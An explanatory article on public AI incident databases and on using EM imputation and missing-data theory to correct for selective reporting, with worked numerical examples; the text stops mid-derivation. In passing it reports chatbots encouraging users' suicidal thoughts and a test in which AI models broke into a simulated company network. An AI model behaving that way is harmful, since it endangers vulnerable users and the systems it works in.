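# Correcting AI incident databases for selective reporting: what EM-style imputation can and cannot do

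## What AI incident databases record and what they miss

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system plays a part in harm, such as a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian or a lawyer filing a brief full of cases that a chatbot invented. Several organisations have kept public databases of such events since the late 2010s. The idea comes from aviation, where investigators log crashes and close calls so that engineers and airlines can avoid repeating them. Researchers, journalists and governments use the AI databases to say which harms are common, which are growing and whose systems appear repeatedly.

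AI incident databases hold only the cases that someone noticed, blamed on AI, reported and catalogued, and unreported cases are probably of a different kind. The best-known statistical tool for incomplete records is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the missing data from a model and refitting the model to the completed data. The usefulness of such tools for AI incidents depends on how cases get into a database and what keeps others out.

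### Three public databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) was one of the first incident collections to deal only with AI. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), its founder, Sean McGregor, recounts beginning work on it in late 2018 with help from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, and later co-founding the Responsible AI Collaborative to run it. Under the current rules, set out in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* by Atherton and McGregor (2026), an incident is any event in which an AI system allegedly played a part in "harm or near harm" to a person, property or the environment. Editors do not judge whether the allegation is true. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but one that senses the fault and shuts itself down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard worked.

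The first records in the AI Incident Database (AIID) came from Google searches. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant drew search terms from a starter set of links and read the promising results on the first three pages. Today anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. They look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and at least one adequate source. AIID held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). By late September, the newest entry on its front page was numbered 1697.

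The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is an almost entirely automated database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model removes groups that appear irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where an AI system led directly or indirectly to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then also classify the individual articles, and each group gets the most common label. News is currently the only source, though the OECD plans to add open submissions and court rulings.

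In spring 2026 the OECD's *AIM* listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. At the start of December its front page gave a combined figure of about 19,533, some 600 more than three weeks earlier, or roughly 28 new entries a day. At that rate, AIM adds more entries in a week than the 148 incidents AIID added from May through July, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). Automatic collection and the inclusion of hazards each account for much of the difference. Some of the hazards are very speculative. One of the newest entries in December was a former OpenAI researcher's warning that superintelligent AI could wipe up to $500 trillion off the world's assets.

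The third collection is the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), an independent project that Charlie Pownall founded in 2019. Because it includes controversies, it covers cases that the other two collections might exclude, such as Adobe training an image generator on competitors' pictures. Anyone can submit a case, and editors review it before publication. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted 905 entries on 5 May 2024, when AIID had 657.

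*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident, which covers sudden events that cause or might cause harm, such as a loss or an emergency, but only if the event "becomes public". Under this definition, an event that stays secret is not an incident, so the repository is not missing an incident when it leaves that event out. Anyone estimating unreported incidents needs a definition that does not require the event to become public.

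### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues picture the route into a database as a funnel with six filters, which an incident has to pass in order.

1. Detection: the harm happens and somebody can see it. A loan applicant rarely learns that a model marked her down. Some harms are visible only in aggregate. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, cite YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly pushed election-fraud videos hardest at the viewers who already doubted the result. A single viewer could not have spotted the pattern.
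2. Attribution: someone recognises the harm as an AI failure. A wrongful arrest looks like ordinary police error until a lawyer finds the face-recognition match behind it.
3. Recording: someone writes the harm down and the record survives. Companies are the best placed to do this, and McGregor thinks liability law gives them a strong reason not to, since a frank internal account of what went wrong is what a plaintiff's lawyer would most like to obtain.
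4. Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it. Reporting laws do little for public databases here, because the EU's and California's send reports to officials with no duty to publish them.
5. Capture: the database picks the report up. Most AIID contributors work passively, Mengesha and colleagues found; they happen to read an article and send it in. They are also few. In Agarwal and Nene's data four named people had submitted about half of all AIID incidents.
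6. Scope: the report fits the definition. AIID's editors normally turn away service outages, fabricated citations that someone caught in a private draft, and statistical studies that identify no particular event. The boundary also moves, since the AI Incident Database describes its criteria as "adaptive" and its rule set as growing.

A single editor's interests can change which incidents pass the fifth filter. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that manipulated videos around an election there caught his attention, so he went back through the local press to find what the international news had missed. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Equally patient searches of other countries' local papers might also turn up many more incidents.

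The chance that an incident of a given kind gets through all six filters is its reporting probability. Write $p_1$ for the chance of passing the first filter, $p_2$ for the chance of passing the second once past the first, and so on. Then

$$\pi = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6 .$$

Each factor is conditional on the earlier ones, so the formula holds whether or not the filters are independent. Because the factors multiply, biases that look mild at each stage become severe by the end; Mengesha and colleagues write that they "compound multiplicatively".

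Suppose that 1,000 incidents of kind A and 1,000 of kind B happen in a year, and that an A incident has a 0.9 chance of passing each of the six filters, while a B incident has a 0.6 chance. The reporting probabilities are $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ and $0.6^6 \approx 0.047$, so the database ends up with about 531 A records and 47 B records. A reader would conclude that A is about eleven times as common as B, although the two are equally common and A's chance at each filter is only 1.5 times B's. A single filter can also cause severe underreporting. If people trace only one case in a hundred back to AI, the reporting probability cannot exceed 0.01, however diligent the journalists and editors are.

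Mengesha and colleagues do not quantify the real filters, but they do describe which incidents are likely to be recorded. For example, a chatbot in the United States produces shocking output that goes viral and the company has to issue a statement, or a self-driving car kills someone and a regulator investigates. As an unlikely case, they imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No claimant has the money to sue, no reporter covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. Cases such as algorithmic bias that surfaces through litigation fall in between.

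This ranking is based on expert judgement rather than measurement, though AIID's editors, Atherton and McGregor, share it. They expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented in the database. The raw counts are consistent with this but cannot prove it. Agarwal and Nene found that 46.9% of AIAAIC's entries concerned the United States alone, against 5.9% for China and 2.3% for India. But a complete database might also contain a disproportionate number of US incidents, because Americans build and use a great deal of AI.

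### Blank fields, absent incidents and missing exposure

People who call incident data incomplete can mean any of three things, and each one ruins a different calculation.

A blank field is a value missing from an existing record, for example the incident's severity or the system's developer. Blank fields make it hard to answer questions about the make-up of the recorded incidents, such as what share were severe. They are very common. When Paeth and colleagues reviewed AIID in 2024, it held more than 750 incidents. Only 214 had labels from a taxonomy of harms designed by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and 188 had labels from a second taxonomy that covers technical causes of failure. Sidhu and colleagues report that two years later no taxonomy yet covered the whole database.

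Some of those fields are blank because no annotator has filled them in yet. Others are blank because the facts are unavailable, for example because the company never said which model it used or the logs no longer exist. Paeth and colleagues expect some facts to stay unattainable even if reporting becomes compulsory. Under AIID's current rules, editors leave a developer unnamed rather than guess. AIM instead uses a language model to fill in severity, harm type and other fields from three top-ranked news articles. Its records therefore look more complete, but the values in those fields are inferred from press coverage.

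An absent incident is one that happened but has no record. Absent incidents distort estimates of both the number of incidents and the mix of kinds, as in the example of A and B. Filling in every blank in the existing records would not recover any of them.

Exposure is the amount of AI use from which harm could arise, such as miles driven or conversations held. Without it nobody can say how dangerous a system is per use, even with a perfect list of incidents. For one kind of incident the relation is

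$$n = E \times h \times \pi ,$$

where $n$ is the number of records, $E$ the exposure, $h$ the number of incidents per unit of exposure and $\pi$ the reporting probability. If $n$ doubles, people may be using the systems twice as much, the systems may have become twice as harmful, or journalists may have become twice as interested. A method that recovered every absent incident would deliver the product $E \times h$. To get $h$ someone would still have to measure $E$, and incident databases do not contain it. AIM's front page offers a substitute of sorts when it notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That divides by how much journalists write about AI, which may have little to do with how much people use it.

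The number of incidents can rise while the rate of harm falls, and a count of incidents alone can't reveal the fall. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations in 2024 in which they sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from about 60% to about 33%. The estimate is shaky because it applies figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every chatbot on the market. When the researchers simulated their own uncertainty, they gave 59% of the weight to the interpretation that use grew while the rate fell.

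### What counts as one incident

The value of $n$ depends on what counts as one incident. The databases differ on this, and neither AIID nor AIM uses a single unit throughout.

A record in an AI incident database can represent anything from a single death to tens of thousands of conversations, partly because the databases include composite stories, which are articles about a pattern or a warning rather than an event. For their self-harm study, Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search AIID for matching incidents, and it found two in 2024 and twelve in 2025. Of the twelve, six concerned individual people, three were safety tests in which researchers had drawn out harmful replies, and three were composites, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The model estimated that the twelve records together covered between 10,014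 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them from two of the composites.

Editors also file clusters of related harms as one incident, often for good reasons. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, is a single AIID entry. A fault in Discord's moderation system that reportedly banned more than 8,000 users is also a single entry. Paeth and colleagues see a tension between keeping one umbrella record and keeping a record for each victim, and Sidhu and colleagues list the choice as an open problem in the field. AIID's rules sometimes allow both, so a disinformation campaign and one video from it may have separate records.

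AIM tends to err in the other direction, by splitting one event into several entries. Its pipeline adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to become a separate event. Coverage of a death can continue for years, through a lawsuit, a settlement and retrospective features. A later lawsuit, which AIID files as another report under the same incident, may become a new incident in AIM. The pipeline compares each new event with the ten most similar existing entries and uses a model to decide whether to merge them, but this catches only some repeats. AIM had 8 entries that matched the self-harm question in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed composites and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

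Merging also goes wrong. On 1 December 2026 AIM had an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks. A second entry with the same date combined cyberattacks on Canadian government services with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that under-reporting is so heavy that even a database with some double counting gives a reasonable lower bound for most harms. That must be right for harms like an obscure lender penalising people for their postcode. It is less safe to assume for harms that the press follows closely, since those 77 entries cover three cases. They propose fixing the unit before counting anything, using a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which countable event matters and over what period. Any estimate of missing incidents also requires a definition of what counts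 as one incident.

Even after an analyst has cleaned the records, they cover only incidents that passed all six filters. The analyst could fit a model to these records, then use it to fill in their blank fields and infer the incidents with no record. This is a proposal rather than an established practice, since nobody appears to have published an EM completion of an AI incident database. The question is whether a model fitted only to reported incidents can supply the unreported ones.

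## Missing at random, missing not at random, and the EM algorithm

Blank fields are easier to handle than absent incidents, because the record exists and its other fields may help to predict the empty one. How much they help depends on why the field is blank. Statisticians sort these reasons into three classes, a scheme that grew out of Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). The class matters because the ordinary EM algorithm can give misleading estimates when the missing values themselves influence which fields are blank.

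### Three classes of missing value

Let $Y$ be everything the existing records would contain if no field were blank. It consists of the recorded values, $Y_{obs}$, and the missing values, $Y_{mis}$. Let $R$ be a list with a 1 for each filled field and a 0 for each blank one. Each class of missingness is a condition on the probability of $R$.

Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) if

$$P(R \mid Y_{obs}, Y_{mis}) = P(R),$$

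so that the chance of a blank has nothing to do with the incident. A disk fault that wiped the severity from a random tenth of the records would leave blanks of this kind.

Values are missing at random (MAR) if

$$P(R \mid Y_{obs}, Y_{mis}) = P(R \mid Y_{obs}).$$

When values are missing at random (MAR), blanks can be much more common in some kinds of record than in others, as long as the chance of a blank doesn't also depend on the missing value. Suppose every record lists its sector, and editors often leave out the severity of chatbot incidents but seldom that of vehicle incidents. The severities are MAR if, within each sector, severe and mild incidents are equally likely to have their severity left out. The name is unfortunate, since few people would ordinarily call that pattern random.

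Values are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance of a blank depends on $Y_{mis}$ even after allowing for $Y_{obs}$. Severities would be MNAR if companies kept quiet about their worst chatbot incidents.

Later authors often cite Rubin for definitions that differ from his. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, point out that the 1976 paper did not mention MCAR, and that its definition of MAR concerned only the pattern of missing values that actually occurred. Most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. Heitjan and Diggle disagreed in print over this difference. Heitjan described a variable that could have gone missing but happened to be present for everyone in the sample, and called the data MAR. Diggle replied that they were not, because the variable's value affected its chance of going missing.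 Rubin's weaker condition is enough for finding the best-fitting model from one dataset. The stronger one matters for standard errors and confidence intervals, which describe how an estimate would vary from sample to sample.

### When an analyst can ignore the cause of the blanks

Under MAR an analyst can usually leave $R$ out of the model altogether. Let $\theta$ stand for the facts of interest about the incidents, such as the severe share in each sector, and let $\phi$ describe how blanks arise. The probability of everything the analyst can see is

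$$P(Y_{obs}, R; \theta, \phi) = \int P(Y_{obs}, Y_{mis}; \theta)\, P(R \mid Y_{obs}, Y_{mis}; \phi)\, dY_{mis}.$$

The integral adds up the possibilities for the hidden values. If the data are MAR, the factor for $R$ does not vary with $Y_{mis}$ and can move outside the integral:

$$P(Y_{obs}, R; \theta, \phi) = P(R \mid Y_{obs}; \phi) \times P(Y_{obs}; \theta).$$

Only the last factor contains $\theta$, so the best-fitting value of $\theta$ is the same whether or not the analyst models the blanks.

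The argument also needs $\theta$ and $\phi$ to be separate, meaning that learning one would reveal nothing about the other. Statisticians call missingness ignorable when the data are MAR and the parameters are separate. Rubin showed that these are the weakest general conditions under which leaving out the missing-data process always gives correct likelihood-based or Bayesian inferences. Separateness could fail if editors assigned annotators to each sector in proportion to its share of severe incidents. The number of labelled chatbot records would then carry information about how severe chatbot incidents are, and an analyst who ignored it would lose some precision, which is a mild problem compared with the bias that can follow when MAR fails.

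Ignorability lets an analyst ignore the process that made the blanks, but it doesn't justify dropping the incomplete records, as many statistical packages do by default. Dropping them is safe under MCAR, because the remaining records are a random sample of the whole, but it generally isn't safe under MAR. For example, if chatbot records are the ones with blanks, vehicles will be overrepresented in the records that remain.

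### Sorting the blanks in incident records

Many records in the AI Incident Database lack labels from Georgetown's taxonomy of harms. Suppose the labels were blank only because annotators had not reached those records. If the annotators worked in order of record number, the blanks depended only on that number, which is known for every record, so the missing labels were MAR. If they started with the incidents that had the most press coverage, the labels were still MAR, provided that the analyst's model includes the number of reports. But if they read the reports and started with the incidents that seemed severe, the blanks depended on severity, and the severity labels were MNAR. A log of how annotators chose their records would help show which case applies. Editors could also make the blanks MCAR by drawing the next batch for annotation at random from the whole database.

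Some labels are empty because they don't apply, not because data are missing. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy covers the technical causes of system failures. A malicious deepfake may involve no such failure, since the software may have done what its user wanted. Paeth and colleagues conclude that there is no need to apply the taxonomy to such incidents. A model that filled in the blank would invent a malfunction. An analyst therefore has to separate "not applicable" from "not yet labelled" before deciding which class a blank belongs to, and an empty cell alone does not show the difference.

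Missing developer names are harder to correct for. When a fraudster clones a voice, a popular commercial product may leave a watermark or a billing record that identifies it, whereas a model running on the fraudster's own computer may leave neither. The chance that the developer field is blank then depends on who made the tool, even among incidents whose other recorded details match, so the field is MNAR. Filling in the blanks from voice-cloning cases with a named developer would attribute too many of the unidentified cases to the makers of popular commercial products.

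The developer field would become MAR if the database recorded whether police had examined the audio and if police could trace every developer's tools equally well, because the blanks would then depend only on whether an examination took place. In practice, some tools will probably stay harder to trace than others, so recording examinations would reduce the problem without removing it.

Companies sometimes know how many people an incident harmed but decline to publish the number. If they publish small counts and withhold large ones, the victim count is MNAR. A disclosure law could change that. Suppose some countries required companies to publish every count, and in the others each company decided by some rule unrelated to the count. The counts would then be MAR, because the database records the country. If a law instead required publication only above 500 victims, and companies published no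 other counts, the counts would still be MNAR, because whether one was missing would depend on its size. But an analyst would know that each missing count was 500 or less, and could build that range into the model.

If a company never publishes any counts, its counts are still formally MAR, because the blanks depend only on the company's name, which is on the record. But this case violates a requirement in Mao's lecture notes *Missing Data* that every combination of observed values have some chance of a complete record. There are no published counts from that company to learn from, so the analyst can only borrow counts from other companies and hope that they are comparable.

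These cases show that whether a blank field is MAR depends on the rest of the record, and that a single field can contain blanks of several classes. Under ordinary MAR, the sector can influence whether the severity is blank in records that show the sector, but not in records where the sector is blank too, which would be an odd way for annotators to behave. *What is a good imputation under MAR missingness?* (Näf, Scornet and Josse, 2024) discusses a stricter condition, realistic MAR, in which blanks may depend only on fields that are always filled. This is the more sensible condition to check for incident databases, because every record can have an entry number and a publication date, while the harm category is often missing.

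### How the EM algorithm works

Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) named the EM algorithm and gave its general theory in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*. They noted that others had already invented it several times for special problems, and they credited the statistician H. O. Hartley with many of the ideas.

The aim is to find the $\theta$ that makes the observed data most probable. This means maximising the observed-data log-likelihood,

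$$L(\theta) = \log \int P(Y_{obs}, Y_{mis}; \theta)\, dY_{mis}.$$

With complete data, the maximisation is often trivial. For example, the best estimate of the share of incidents that are severe is the number of severe incidents divided by the total number of incidents. With blanks, the integral inside the logarithm can make the maximisation awkward. EM replaces it with a series of easier problems, starting from a guess $\theta^{(0)}$ and repeating two steps.

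1. The E-step (expectation) uses the current guess $\theta^{(t)}$ to work out how probable each possible value of the missing data is, and averages the complete-data log-likelihood over those possibilities:

$$Q(\theta \mid \theta^{(t)}) = E\left[\log P(Y_{obs}, Y_{mis}; \theta) \mid Y_{obs}, \theta^{(t)}\right].$$

2. The M-step (maximisation) takes the $\theta$ that makes $Q$ largest as the next guess, $\theta^{(t+1)}$.

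For fields with a few categories, the E-step splits each record with a missing value across the categories. If the current guess is that 34% of chatbot incidents are severe, then a chatbot record with no severity counts as 0.34 of a severe incident and 0.66 of a mild one. The M-step adds up the whole and fractional incidents and recalculates the severe share.

A theorem guarantees that no round of EM can lower $L$. This answers the worry that the procedure is circular because it uses a guess to fill the gaps and then uses the filled gaps to improve the guess. E. M. L. Beale, who opened the discussion of the paper at the Royal Statistical Society, admitted that he and a student had once had this worry.

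To see why, split the complete-data probability into two parts, one for the observed data and one for the missing data given the observed data. Taking logarithms and averaging over the missing data under the current guess gives

$$L(\theta) = Q(\theta \mid \theta^{(t)}) - H(\theta \mid \theta^{(t)}), \qquad H(\theta \mid \theta^{(t)}) = E\left[\log P(Y_{mis} \mid Y_{obs}; \theta) \mid Y_{obs}, \theta^{(t)}\right].$$

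The change in $L$ over one round is therefore

$$L(\theta^{(t+1)}) - L(\theta^{(t)}) = \left[Q(\theta^{(t+1)} \mid \theta^{(t)}) - Q(\theta^{(t)} \mid \theta^{(t)})\right] + \left[H(\theta^{(t)} \mid \theta^{(t)}) - H(\theta^{(t+1)} \mid \theta^{(t)})\right].$$

The $Q$ bracket cannot be negative, because the M-step maximizes $Q$ to obtain $\theta^{(t+1)}$. The $H$ bracket cannot be negative either. By Jensen's inequality, values drawn from a distribution have an average log-probability at least as high under that distribution as under any other. The average here is taken under $\theta^{(t)}$, so $H$ is largest at $\theta^{(t)}$. Therefore $L$ cannot decrease.

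Faster methods lack this guarantee. Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the likelihood to take longer steps, can move towards a low point if it starts from a bad place. Roderick Little, another discussant, listed "because it is stupid, it is safe" among EM's advantages.

### A worked example with 1,000 records

Take an invented database of 1,000 incidents. Every record names the sector, but many have no severity.

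| Sector | Records | Severity filled in | Severe, among those filled in |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vehicles | 400 | 360 | 180 |
| Chatbots | 600 | 240 | 24 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 204 |

In the 600 complete records, 204 incidents, or 34%, were severe. If severities are MAR given the sector, that figure is too high for the whole database, because vehicle incidents are severe far more often than others and make up 60% of the complete records but only 40% of the database.

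Under MAR given the sector, EM estimates one severe share for vehicles and another for chatbots. Call the current guess for chatbots $p^{(t)}$. There are 360 chatbot records without a severity, so the E-step counts $360\,p^{(t)}$ of them as severe. The M-step adds the 24 known severe cases and divides by all 600 chatbot records:

$$p^{(t+1)} = \frac{24 + 360\,p^{(t)}}{600} = 0.04 + 0.6\,p^{(t)}.$$

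With a starting guess of 0.5, the first round gives $0.04 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.34$ and the second gives 0.244. The table continues the sequence and includes the log-likelihood of the 240 chatbot records with known severity, $24\log p + 216\log(1-p)$.

| Round | Severe share of chatbot incidents | Distance from 0.1 | Log-likelihood |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.4000 | −166.4 |
| 1 | 0.3400 | 0.2400 | −115.6 |
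| 2 | 0.2440 | 0.1440 | −94.3 |
| 3 | 0.1864 | 0.0864 | −84.9 |
| 4 | 0.1518 | 0.0518 | −80.8 |
| 10 | 0.1024 | 0.0024 | −78.0 |

The log-likelihood rises throughout, as the theorem requires. It rises by 50.7 in the first round, with 31.3 coming from the $Q$ bracket and 19.4 from the $H$ bracket.

The sequence settles at 0.1, the only value that the formula leaves unchanged. Subtracting 0.1 from both sides shows how quickly it gets there:

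$$p^{(t+1)} - 0.1 = 0.6\,(p^{(t)} - 0.1).$$

For chatbots, each round leaves 60% of the previous error, because 60% of the records have no severity. Only 10% of vehicle records lack a severity, so each round leaves 10% of the error. A starting guess of 0.2 for vehicles goes to 0.47, then 0.497, then 0.4997, converging to 0.5.

With the final estimates, the database contains $400 \times 0.5 = 200$ severe vehicle incidents and $600 \times 0.1 = 60$ severe chatbot incidents, for a total of 260 out of 1,000, or 26%.

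This answer can be calculated without EM. The final chatbot share is 24 divided by 240, the share among chatbot records with a known severity, and the 360 blanks do not change it. Giving each sector its proper weight moved the total from 34% to 26%.

EM becomes useful when different records lack different fields. Suppose the database also held some records with a severity but no sector. On the estimates above, 20% of all incidents are severe vehicle incidents and 6% are severe chatbot incidents. A severe record with no sector would count as $0.20/0.26 \approx 0.77$ of a vehicle incident and 0.23 of a chatbot incident. A mild record with no sector would count as about 0.27 of a vehicle incident and 0.73 of a chatbot incident. These fractions change the estimates of both the sector sizes and the severe shares, which in turn change the fractions. Simple division within sectors would leave out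 the new records, but EM can use them with the same two steps as before. Real incident records are more like this example, with dozens of fields and many patterns of blanks.

### Estimating a share is different from filling in a record

EM's final output in the example is a pair of shares. They imply that about 36 of the 360 chatbot records with severity left blank belong to severe incidents, but not which 36, because all 360 have the same estimated probability of being severe, 0.1. A lawyer or journalist who wants to know whether a particular incident was severe would learn only how often chatbot incidents are severe.

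Single imputation, by contrast, fills each blank with one value and produces a table that looks complete. The most likely value can be a poor choice. Every blank chatbot record is more likely mild than severe, so the analyst would write "mild" 360 times. The completed table would have 24 severe chatbot incidents out of 600, or 4%, even though the estimate used to fill the blanks was 10%. Beale described a related problem for numerical fields, where filling every gap with the expected value makes the data look less variable than they are.

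The usual way to compare imputation methods rewards this mistake. Researchers hide some known values and measure how closely each method guesses them. Näf and colleagues argue that such measures favour best guesses over draws from the range of plausible values, and that best guesses can severely bias later estimates. If a tenth of the hidden severities in the chatbot records are severe, writing "mild" every time is right for 90% of them. Drawing each severity at random, with a 10% chance of "severe", is right for only about 82%. Yet the random draws keep the severe share of the filled-in values near 10%, while the best guesses reduce it to zero.

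Filling the blanks with random draws still understates the uncertainty. If an analyst treats all 600 chatbot severities as observed, the standard error of the severe share is about 0.012. Only 240 were actually observed, which gives a standard error of 0.019. Multiple imputation corrects for this by creating several completed copies of the table. For each copy, the analyst first draws a plausible severe share, because the estimate of 0.1 is itself uncertain, and then uses it to draw the missing values. She runs the same analysis on every copy, averages the results, and adds the variation between copies to the reported uncertainty. Statisticians devised the method for public datasets whose builders and users are different people, which is also true of AI incident databases.

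EM in its basic form gives no standard errors either, as Little noted when the Royal Statistical Society discussed the paper in December 1976. T. J. Orchard of Britain's census office told the same meeting that he had met people who analysed data with 30% missing as though the gaps made no difference. The discussant Cedric Smith pointed out that, for a single parameter, the correct variance is the variance that complete data would give divided by $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the fraction of the error that remains after each round. Dempster and colleagues endorsed this method in their reply. For the chatbot share, the complete-data variance is $0.1 \times 0.9 / 600 = 0.00015$. Dividing by $1 - 0.6$ gives 0.000375, whose square root is the correct standard error of 0.019.

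Both EM and multiple imputation normally assume MAR. The choice between them depends mostly on whether the user wants one set of estimates or a dataset that other people can analyse. Neither method corrects a wrong assumption about why values are missing.

### Slow convergence and local maxima

Dempster and colleagues proved that the link between missing data and speed holds generally. Near the solution, the share of the error that remains after each round equals the largest fraction of information lost to missing data. In the genetic example that opens their paper, about 13% of the error remains after each round, and eight rounds give the answer to seven decimal places. Rolf Sundberg reported that the fraction was sometimes above 98% in his own work, which he judged too high for EM to be practicable. Reducing an error of 0.4 to below 0.0005 takes 14 rounds if 60% of the error remains after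 each round, and 331 rounds if 98% remains.

A modern computer runs 331 rounds of a small problem in an instant, so the remaining danger is stopping too early. Programs commonly stop when the estimate barely moves, but if 0.98 of the error survives each round, the distance left is 49 times the last step. An estimate that has just moved by 0.001 can still be 0.049 from the answer. This could easily happen in an incident model with a nearly empty field, such as the name of the underlying AI model in fraud cases.

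EM may also raise the likelihood to the wrong peak. If $L$ has several peaks, EM generally climbs the nearest one in its path and stays there. Gordon Murray gave the 1976 meeting a small example with two numerical variables and twelve observations. Four observations have both values and show no correlation, while the other eight have only one value each. The likelihood has two equally high peaks, at correlations of 0.5 and −0.5, so the starting guess determines whether the estimated correlation is positive or negative. Murray said that two different starting points commonly led to different peaks in about 5% of his simulated datasets. In a real dataset with eight variables, two runs agreed on nearly everything except one variance, which differed by a factor of 30.

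The likelihood in the severity example has a single peak, so EM reaches 0.1 from every starting guess. More elaborate incident models may have several peaks, especially models that sort incidents into types that no annotator has labelled. The standard precaution is to run EM from many starting points and compare the final likelihoods.

Comparing likelihoods does not help when the data leave a quantity unidentified, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine its value. The likelihood then has a flat ridge, along which many values fit equally well. Dempster and colleagues showed that EM still converges in such cases, to some point on the ridge. The program stops normally and prints a number, although a different starting point could have produced another number that fits equally well.

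Convergence is also not evidence that the blanks are MAR. Suppose an analyst ran EM on the 1,000 records without using the sector, assuming one severe share for all incidents. Each round would compute $(204 + 400\,p^{(t)})/1000$, and the estimate would settle at 34%, the same figure as from the complete records alone. It would converge faster than the chatbot estimate converges to 0.1, because only 0.4 of the error would remain after each round. The likelihood would rise at every step, but the estimate would still be wrong if severities are MAR only given the sector.

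Including the sector removes that error, but the calculation still uses only the counts of chatbot records, with 24 severe, 216 mild and 360 with no severity recorded. If companies had tended to withhold the severity of their worst chatbot incidents, the database could contain the same counts. EM would again pass through 0.34 and 0.244 and stop at 0.1.

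## Blank fields: why the records cannot reveal their own bias

In *Identifiability of Normal and Normal Mixture Models With Nonignorable Missing Data*, Miao, Ding and Geng (2015) define identification as the requirement that any two models that predict the same observed data also predict the same missing data. When this requirement isn't met, a bigger sample doesn't fix the problem. For example, if supporters of one party tend to hang up on pollsters, calling more people only gives a more precise measure of the views of those who stay on the line.

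The severe share among the 600 invented chatbot records, of which 24 are severe, 216 mild and 360 blank, is unidentified. Let $s$ be the true severe share. Let $r_S$ and $r_M$ be the recording probabilities, meaning the chance that the record of a severe or a mild incident includes its severity. A model fits the counts exactly if

$$s\,r_S = \frac{24}{600} = 0.04, \qquad (1-s)\,r_M = \frac{216}{600} = 0.36.$$

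These are two equations with three unknowns, so many combinations satisfy them.

| $r_S$ | $r_M$ | Severe share | Severe incidents among the 360 blanks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 10% | 36 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 20% | 96 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 40% | 216 |

The top row repeats the earlier MAR estimate. In the other two, companies are assumed to be more likely to withhold information about severe incidents than about mild ones. The log-likelihood is −481.8 in all three rows, and the rows would still fit equally well with six million records in the same proportions. Other severe shares, from 4% to 64%, fit just as well.

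### Why fit cannot settle the matter

The tie is an instance of a general result. Molenberghs and colleagues argued in 2008 that every MNAR model has a MAR counterpart that fits the observed data equally well. They construct it by keeping the recorded values and refilling the blanks according to the MNAR model's overall distribution, ignoring why they are blank. Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026) point out in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* that the refilled version always fits as well as the original but is MAR only under a special condition.

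In the chatbot records, refilling the 360 blanks of the 20% model with 20% severe incidents gives 72 severe incidents, which together with the 24 known ones make up 16% of the total. The fit is still perfect, but the recording probabilities are now 0.25 for severe incidents and 0.43 for the rest, so the new model is MNAR too. An older theorem by Robins and Gill (1997) solves this problem for fields with a finite number of possible values. It proves that for any observed frequencies there is a MAR model that fits them, provided that the analyst does not restrict the complete data. For the chatbots, this is the 10% model.

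Analysts therefore can't choose between MAR and MNAR by fit alone. Hiding some of the 240 known severities and checking how well each model predicts them doesn't help, because the models disagree only about the other 360. An MNAR model can fit better than a MAR one only if the analyst has restricted the models, for instance by assuming a bell curve, and the comparison then depends on that restriction.

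A little outside knowledge may be enough to settle the question, because any one of the three unknowns determines the other two. If a leaked company log showed that one severe incident in five reached the database with its severity recorded, $r_S$ would be 0.2 and the severe share 20%. Editors could also investigate a random 50 of the 360 blanks. They would expect to find about 5 severe incidents under the 10% model, 13 under the 20% model and 30 under the 40% model.

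### EM with a model of the blanks

An analyst who suspects MNAR can include the recording probabilities in the model and have EM estimate them along with $s$. The E-step then takes account of how likely each kind of incident was to leave a blank. It counts each blank record as this fraction of a severe incident:

$$w = \frac{s(1-r_S)}{s(1-r_S) + (1-s)(1-r_M)}.$$

The M-step updates all three unknowns:

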